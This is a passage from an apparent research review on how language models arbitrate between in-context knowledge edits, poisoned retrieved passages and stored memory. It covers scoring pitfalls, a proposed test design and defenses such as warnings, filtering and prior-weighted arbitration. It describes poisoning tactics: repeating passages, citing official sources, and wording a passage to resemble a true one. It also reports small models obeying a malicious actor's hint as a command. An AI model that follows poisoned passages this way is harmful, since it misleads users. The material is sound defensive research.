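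The results don't transfer directly to in-context edits, because the two kinds of edit differ in ways that have opposite effects. After a weight edit, the new fact isn't in the prompt, so the distracting text is the only text the model can draw on. An in-context edit puts the new fact in the prompt but leaves the old one in the weights, where it can support a contradicting passage.

### Three answers and a two-answer score

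Even with an edit and a poisoned passage in the same prompt, the usual CounterFact score could give the wrong result, because it compares only Rome with Paris and ignores Berlin, the answer in the poisoned passage. These probabilities are invented:

| Prompt | Paris | Rome | Berlin | Other | Model's answer | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit alone | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.125 | Rome | Yes |
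| Edit and poisoned passage | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Berlin | Yes |

The passage changes the model's answer but not the score. In this example it takes 60% of the probability of every other answer and gives it to Berlin, so Rome remains two and a half times as probable as Paris. More generally, if a passage moves a share q of the probability from every other answer to Berlin, the comparison becomes

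(1 − q) · P(Rome) > (1 − q) · P(Paris),

which has the same result for any q below 1. Edit success could stay at 100% while the model gave the attacker's answer every time.

Scoring the attack against the stored answer creates the opposite problem. If the probabilities were 0.10 for Paris, 0.50 for Rome and 0.35 for Berlin, the model would answer Rome, but the attack would still count as a success because Berlin was more probable than Paris. With the same outputs, one researcher could report that the edit always worked and another that the attack always worked. Neighbour success can also miss the effect of the contradicting passage. If the passage made Berlin the most probable location for the Louvre too, the test would still pass as long as Paris was more probable than Rome.

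Xie and colleagues published both kinds of measure, and the two diverged widely. On 149 zsRE cases that repeated the old answer's name, Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in 65.8% of cases but produced it in only 27.5%. So in at least 38% of cases, the old answer was more probable than the new one, but the model answered something else.

Searching the generated text is better, but it can misclassify answers. Under Park and colleagues' rule, "Berlin, not Rome" would count as a successful edit because it contains Rome and leaves out Paris, while "Rome, not Paris" would count as a failure because it mentions Paris. A safer method is to sort every answer into one of five groups: the stored answer, the edit's answer, the passage's answer, a refusal, or anything else. Answers that report the disagreement without choosing a side could form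 a sixth group, since for some systems that would be the best response. The groups' shares then add up to 100%.

### What a fair test would include

A fair test should give the two texts equal chances apart from the feature under study. In most of the experiments above, one side was longer, came in greater numbers, or was the only side the model could also check against memory. The following conditions would separate these influences:

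| Edit | Passage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | Berlin | The main contest |
| Berlin | Rome | Shows whether the model follows the role or the claim |
| Rome | Paris | A passage that agrees with memory |
| Rome | Unrelated text of the same length | Shows how much any extra text weakens the edit |

The swap in the second row matters because one false answer may be more believable than another. If the model answers Rome in both of the first two rows, its answer depends on the claim rather than its source. If it answers Rome and then Berlin, it follows the edit regardless of what the edit states.

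The swap is even more informative for genuine updates. If a true edit names Keir Starmer and a false passage names someone else, swapping the names produces a malicious edit and a true document. One test would then cover both cases, and a good model should answer "Starmer" in each. The test also needs false edits so that researchers can compare the results with CounterFact.

The fourth row helps separate the effect of memory from the effect of a passage that repeats the stored answer. If the model answers "Paris" in 10% of cases with an unrelated passage and 45% with one that supports Paris, the supporting passage has added 35 percentage points. A set of invented facts, like Shepard's, would show how the model chooses between the texts when it has no stored answer.

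The prompt should contain one correction and one contradicting document of the same length, whether a sentence or a paragraph. Researchers could then add more poisoned passages to reproduce attacks such as PoisonedRAG. The labels should stay the same throughout, because marking one text as trustworthy would be a separate influence. Both texts should name the question in the same way, because this strongly affected Shepard's results.

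Every condition needs a version with the edit before the passage and one with the edit after it. Order is harder to test with IKE than with a bare edit because IKE's demonstrations go straight from a new fact to a question, and a passage between the edit and the question breaks that pattern. If the edit then fails, the cause could be the interruption or the passage's claim. The unrelated passage would help tell them apart. Another version could also put the passage's claim in IKE's "New Fact" format, to test whether the format makes the model favor a claim regardless of its source.

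Before putting an edit and a contradicting passage in the same prompt, researchers should test each question with neither text, with only the edit, and with only the passage. Otherwise, a passage might seem to override an edit that would have failed by itself. The main result should come from facts for which each text changed the model's answer by itself, and researchers should publish the results for all facts alongside it. The full results matter because selected cases can make a failure look far more common than it is, as Xie and colleagues' dataset shows.

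These tests would take little computing power. Four conditions in two orders, with and without demonstrations, make 16 prompts per fact, and the separate checks add eight. With 400 true updates and 400 false edits, that is 19,200 prompts per model. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points when the true rate is near 50%, which is small enough to detect a large preference for either side. Neighbour questions would add more prompts, but they are needed to check whether an edit that resists poison also changes answers that should stay the same.

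## What makes a model follow one source over another

Whether a model follows an edit in its prompt, a retrieved document or what it learned in training depends partly on how firmly it has stored the original answer. It also depends on how often each claim appears in the prompt, what source each text names and what the surrounding instructions say about it. Researchers have varied these factors one at a time. Most of the factors affect true and false text alike, so a method that makes a model more likely to follow an operator's correction usually makes it more likely to follow a stale or malicious edit too.

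### Confidence in the stored fact

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five large models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The questions fell into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. Each question came with one sentence stating a false answer.

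In one condition, the models saw only that sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that contradicted it. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts (%) | Sentence alone, well-known facts (%) | After own answer, obscure facts (%) | After own answer, well-known facts (%) |
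|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the sentence stood alone, only Llama held on to well-known facts much more often than obscure ones. After the models had given their own answers, the difference was large for every model except Gemini. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts, but it belongs to the obscure ones.)

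An earlier answer also puts the stored fact into the prompt as text, so in the second condition the conflict is partly between two texts. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 84.0% of the time when its earlier answer appeared in its own turn, and 98.2% of the time when the user's message only reported that answer. An operator might therefore try putting a correction in an earlier model turn. That could easily fail for facts the model tends to contradict, since Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B usually contradicted a false statement placed at the start of its answer.

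Page views are an imperfect measure of confidence. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they gave up were already wrong. When the user reported the earlier answer, Llama adopted the false sentence in 83.0% of cases where that answer had been wrong and 56.6% where it had been right. An outdated fact about a prime minister differs from other errors because it may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data while it was true. Models are probably less likely to accept a correction to such a fact, just as Llama was less likely to adopt the false sentence when its earlier answer was right.

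To find the origin of this behaviour, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people (*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*). They changed one property of the training text at a time, then gave the models prompts that contradicted what they had learned.

| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| One description of each person per document | The model recalls facts but can't use the prompt |
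| Two descriptions of each person per document | The model can do both, and follows the prompt in a conflict |
| Two descriptions, with 1% of facts in the first one altered | The model comes to follow memory, and reads facts about new people from the prompt only 31.5% of the time |
| The same, with some people far more common than others | The model follows memory for common people and the prompt for rare ones, and reads facts about new people 84.0% of the time |

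The last row resembles ordinary web text, which repeats itself, contains occasional errors and mentions a few subjects far more than the rest. The small number of errors trained the model not to always rely on the prompt, while the people who appeared rarely in the text trained it to keep using the prompt.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, can reverse a model's preference for its stored answer. Pythia-6.9B gave its stored answer in 86.8% of conflicts before instruction tuning and 18.3% afterwards. For Olmo-7B, the figure fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. This may help explain why the chat models in Jeripity Venkata's tests followed a lone false sentence so readily.

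For systems that retrieve from unreliable sources, Kim and colleagues suggest adding contradictory text to this later training so that the model relies more on memory. If the system also uses edits, such training would probably weaken the operator's corrections too, because the model would learn to rely less on everything in the prompt.

### Memory and context inside the model

Which source a model follows depends partly on its attention heads. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues that found "memory heads", which mainly bring up stored answers, and "context heads", which mainly bring in information from the prompt. A head can do some of both. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, a paper by Li, Chen and Tong at ICML 2025, concerns heads that carry memory and context together. Switching off such a head to suppress the old answer could also weaken the model's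 use of the edit.

Kim and colleagues saw a related change during training. As their models lost the ability to read facts about new people from the prompt, attention moved from the surrounding text to the person's name. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL also looked up stored facts at the name.

These findings concern conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt. They explain much less about conflicts between two texts in the prompt, such as an edit and a poisoned passage, because an attention head that copies from one can also copy from the other.

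### Named sources

To study two conflicting texts without interference from memory, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used fictional people, buildings, events and other subjects. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked 13 open models which version was right. The models first saw each pair without sources and then with an invented source for each table. If C is the prompt without sources and C′ the same prompt with them, the preference for the source of answer A is

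SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C).

Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to choose answer A for other reasons.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the models gave it an average probability below 13%, although nothing in the prompt settled the question.

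An attacker can exploit this ranking by naming an official source in a poisoned passage. An operator can also name an official source in an edit, but the model would then give the edit the same weight even after it went out of date.

Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor way to predict which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly about 15 pairs of source types, giving 195 comparisons across the models. In 38 of them, the model named one type as more credible but had significantly favoured the other when answering.

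### Repetition and order

Repeating a claim could overturn the ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues put a government agency's table against a social media user's, then strengthened the user's side in three ways:

| Change to the social media side | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
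| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

Printing the table twice made every model favour the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. The effect of repetition fits Su and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned passages in a prompt mattered more than their share of it.

An operator could repeat a correction to make the model more likely to follow it, though the experiment didn't include edits. Repetition would strengthen an outdated correction just as much, and an attacker can plant several copies of a passage. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but reworded copies are harder to catch.

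Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced its effect without restoring the original ranking in most cases. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. If f_t is the original model, f_s the model in training, U the prompt without repetition and R the prompt with it, the training minimises

L = 0.2 · KL( f_t(U) ‖ f_s(U) ) + 0.8 · KL( f_t(U) ‖ f_s(R) ).

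The first term keeps the model's original preferences, and the second teaches it to disregard the extra copy. Combined with a prompt to consider the sources, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in the government and social media comparison. But agreement between documents is sometimes real evidence. If three accurate articles contradict a stale edit, a model trained this way may give too little weight to the second and third.

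The effect of order is harder to assess from this study because Schuster and colleagues presented every pair in both orders to cancel it out. They found that models that favoured a position more strongly showed weaker preferences between sources, with a rank correlation of −0.4. The effects of order and source labels therefore seem to trade off, but the correlation doesn't show how much placing an edit first or last would increase its influence.

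### A professor, a dog and a malicious actor

Models also give weight to sources that deserve none. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models on multiple-choice questions followed by a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." Other versions replaced the professor with a friend, a dog or a malicious actor trying to mislead the model. The study sampled 200 to 500 answers per question for each kind of hint to measure changes in answer probabilities as well as changed answers.

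They expressed these changes in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the suggested answer. On this scale a given hint had about the same average effect whether the model had been inclined towards the answer or against it, except near the extremes. The effect was close to

Δ = α_s + η(q, i),

where α_s depends on the source s, and η on the question q and the suggested answer i. The second term means that some questions were easier to influence whoever gave the hint.

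On Qwen 3.5 2B, the average increase was 3.86 for the professor, 2.40 for the dog and 0.44 for the malicious actor. Increases of that size would raise an answer's probability from 25% to 94%, 79% and 34%, respectively. Gemma 4 E2B gave similar results.

Stating how reliable a source was had a surprisingly small effect. Suppose a predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names a given answer with probability r if that answer is right and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong, so Bayes' rule calls for a log-odds change of

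log( 3r / (1 − r) ).

At 25% accuracy the predictor is only guessing, so the change should be zero. Guo and colleagues measured increases of 2.70 on Qwen and 1.59 on Gemma. Even at a stated accuracy of 0%, which rules out the predictor's answer, the increases were 2.00 and 1.72. Both models did move away from an answer when told that the professor thought it was wrong, so they could use a direct denial better than a statistic.

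The version closest to RAG put the hint inside an excerpt from a question-and-answer website. Some prompts added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model shouldn't rely on its answer. These are the average increases in log-odds:

| Model and source | Excerpt without warning | Excerpt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, professor | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 3.18 | 1.63 |
| Qwen, professor | 3.67 | 1.71 |
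| Qwen, dog | 2.01 | 0.99 |

With the warning, an average excerpt still multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7 to 7.8. On Gemma, the excerpt format also made the dog's hint more persuasive, since the same hint added only 1.91 without that format.

Nearly all the suggested answers in this test were wrong, so it doesn't show how much a warning reduces accuracy when an excerpt is right. But nothing in the warning would help a model tell true excerpts from false ones, and a general warning about retrieved text would presumably make a stale edit harder to correct. The models were also very small, at 2 to 3 billion parameters, and warnings may have more effect on larger ones.

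### Stating an order of trust

Jeripity Venkata's tests of larger models support that last point. The five models answered 100 questions with a false sentence in the prompt under two opposite instructions. Told to use only the document, all of them followed it essentially every time. Told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer much less often:

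| Model | All facts (%) | Obscure facts (%) | Well-known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6 | 55.9 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8 | 76.5 | 39.4 |

(The first column appears to leave out answers that matched neither the sentence nor the stored fact, which is why it can exceed the average of the three groups.) No other influence in the study had such a large effect. Gemini had followed the false sentence almost every time, even after stating its own answer, but resisted it when told to.

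An operator who wants to protect corrections would instead tell the model to trust them first, then the retrieved documents, then its memory. Jeripity Venkata didn't test one text against another, but the results suggest that a strong commercial model would follow such an instruction closely. This is a risk when a correction is wrong. The instruction to use only the document worked even on well-known facts, so a model given a strict order of trust would probably follow a stale correction over a correct document nearly every time.

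A more flexible rule, such as letting a newer document override an older correction, would catch some stale edits, but an attacker could also learn from it what a poisoned passage needs to contain. Jeripity Venkata suggests instead telling the model to check unverified claims against its own knowledge. This is close to Su and colleagues' sceptical prompt and has the same weakness when the model's knowledge is out of date.

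### Instructions and facts

Many models are trained to rank instructions by source, so that a command in the system prompt overrides one in a retrieved document. This ranking doesn't cover factual claims, so it doesn't settle which answer is better when one source gives Rome and another gives Berlin.

An operator can tell the model which source to follow with an instruction such as "If a document contradicts these corrections, answer from the corrections." The model's training to follow instructions then applies directly. If the system prompt contains only the corrected fact, the operator is relying on the model to treat the system prompt's higher authority as a reason to believe the fact.

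The experiments here don't test that assumption. Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt, and Guo and colleagues put their warning in the user's message. The only evidence is indirect. Instruction tuning made Pythia and Olmo much more likely to adopt facts from the prompt, which suggests that training a model to follow instructions can also lead it to accept claims in the prompt. But the prompts in that test didn't rank their sources, so the result shows that the models relied more on the prompt as a whole.

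Some models also seem to confuse claims with commands. In examples that Guo and colleagues selected, Gemma and Qwen treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an order. Gemma wrote that it had to "adhere to the instruction" and chose the suggested answer. A model that reads claims as commands might give extra weight to a fact in the system prompt, but it might equally obey a fact in a poisoned passage. Researchers could check this by moving the same correction between the system prompt and the user's message, with and without an explicit ranking of which sources to trust, in the kind of fair test described earlier.

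### Filtering passages and separating claims

Another way to favour an edit is to remove suspicious passages before the model answers. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, included a simple filter of this kind in a comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was a prompt telling the model to discard implausible claims from the retrieved text. They also tested a prompt telling the model to override the text when it conflicted with established facts, and their own method, Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), which separates the conflicting claims in five steps:

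1. Give the answer that the retrieved text supports.
2. Give the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and check it against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The table shows accuracy on 2,250 questions with falsified text.

| Method | Swapped names (%) | Contradictions (%) | Changed dates (%) | Distracting evidence (%) | Average (%) |
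|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Filtering prompt | 68.0 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Conflict-aware prompt | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| CDD | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

The filter helped with swapped names and contradictions, but not with dates or distracting evidence. A dedicated filter might do better than this prompt. But any filter that relies on the model's memory can reject a true update as false. If the edit is stale and agrees with memory, the filter could discard the only document with the right answer.

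CDD did best overall, but the simpler conflict-aware prompt achieved more than half of CDD's gain over ordinary RAG. CDD also raised accuracy on three Claude models, but only by 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Gemini wrote the falsified texts and was also the model used in the main test, which may have affected its results.

The method is expensive when the retrieved text is right. On the original, unaltered texts, Gemini's accuracy fell from 84.9% with ordinary RAG to 67.2% with CDD. If f is the share of falsified texts, CDD gives more correct answers overall only when

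15.1 · f > 17.7 · (1 − f),

which requires f to be above about 54%. Few operators would keep using a collection in which most of the retrieved text was false. Limiting CDD to questions with an apparent conflict is an obvious remedy, but the gate that Chen and colleagues tried was only about one point more accurate on falsified texts than choosing the same number of questions at random.

CDD would also need changes before it could protect an edit. It compares the retrieved text with memory, but an operator needs a three-way comparison that includes the edit. The check in step 4 could also reject a true update, for the same reason the filter could. If a developer replaced that check with a rule to always follow the edit, a stale edit would override a correct document, however carefully the model had separated their claims.

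### A prior weight instead of a fixed rule

Each of these methods builds in a decision about which source to favour. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that this is the underlying mistake, because the best choice depends on how often the retrieved text is right. They give a system one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining to answer. If π is the share of right texts, a fixed rule has the expected score

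S(π) = π · S_right + (1 − π) · S_wrong,

where S_right and S_wrong are its average scores on right and wrong texts. The graph of this score is a straight line. The best achievable score at each π is the highest of all such lines, which forms a curve that bends upwards. A fixed rule can touch the curve but falls below it wherever a different rule would be better.

Pham and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question the same while changing the facts supplied with it. On Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary reader scored 55.7 on right contexts and −19.1 on wrong ones (scores are multiplied by 100). It would score about 48 if 90% of contexts were right and about 18 if half were.

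AdaCAD strengthens the context's influence when the model's predictions with and without it differ more. A large difference indicates a conflict, but not which side is right. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD gave it almost the same average weight whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On 267 questions that Llama could answer from memory, a wrong context led it to a wrong answer 19.9% of the time without AdaCAD and 69.7% of the time with it.

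Bi and colleagues designed DeCK to help with stubborn edits. It makes a similar comparison between predictions with and without added text. If that text included a poisoned passage, DeCK could strengthen the passage's influence too. An operator could keep the passage in both runs and remove only the edit from one, so that the difference came from the edit alone, but this would still strengthen a wrong edit.

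Pham and Tran's system first has the model generate claims about the question from its parameters, several times over, to see which claims it makes consistently. A small trained network estimates how reliable each claim is. The model then gives one answer from the context and another from its parameters, and a classifier estimates the probability that each is right.

The operator supplies π, and the system adjusts the probability of any answer that came from the context:

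logit P′(a) = logit P(a) + logit π − logit π₀.

Here logit is the log-odds function, and π₀ is the share of correct contexts in the classifier's training data (25%). If the classifier gives the context's answer a probability of 50%, setting π to 90% raises it to about 96%, while setting π to 10% lowers it to 25%. The system gives the most probable answer if its adjusted probability is above 50% and otherwise declines to answer.

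With π set to 25%, the system scored 45.3 on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 35.0 on Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best competing method on each. When Pham and Tran varied the mixture of right and wrong contexts and gave the system the true share, it was never significantly worse than the best competing method. These results come from their development data, and in practice an operator would have to estimate the share.

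The results on other data were mixed. On ClashEval, where 89% of documents contained errors, the system with Llama scored −29.1, which was 11.1 points better than the ordinary reader but well below the −9.5 of a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer. The classifier had become overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. On housing law questions, which Qwen mostly couldn't answer from memory, the system scored 2.0 and the ordinary reader scored 11.4.

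Pham and Tran tested memory against context, but the same reasoning extends to an edit and a passage that disagree. If E is the evidence available to the system, Bayes' rule gives

log [ P(edit right | E) / P(passage right | E) ] = log( ρ_e / ρ_p ) + log [ P(E | edit right) / P(E | passage right) ],

where ρ_e and ρ_p are the shares of such disagreements in which the edit and the passage turn out to be right. Suppose an operator's records show that the edit was right in 90% of past disagreements, the passage in 6% and neither in the rest. The prior odds are then 15 to 1 in favour of the edit. A correct passage could still win, but only if the other evidence favoured it by more than 15 to 1, so this setting would keep many stale edits in use. The operator could reduce that cost by lowering the odds as an edit gets older.

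An attacker makes the estimate less reliable. The adjustment to a new π is exact only if right and wrong texts look the same as they did in the classifier's training data, and an attacker can write a poisoned passage to resemble a right one. The attacker also chooses which question to target. Poisoned passages might be rare in the whole collection but make up most of the text retrieved for that question, so an average taken from past disagreements would be badly wrong there.
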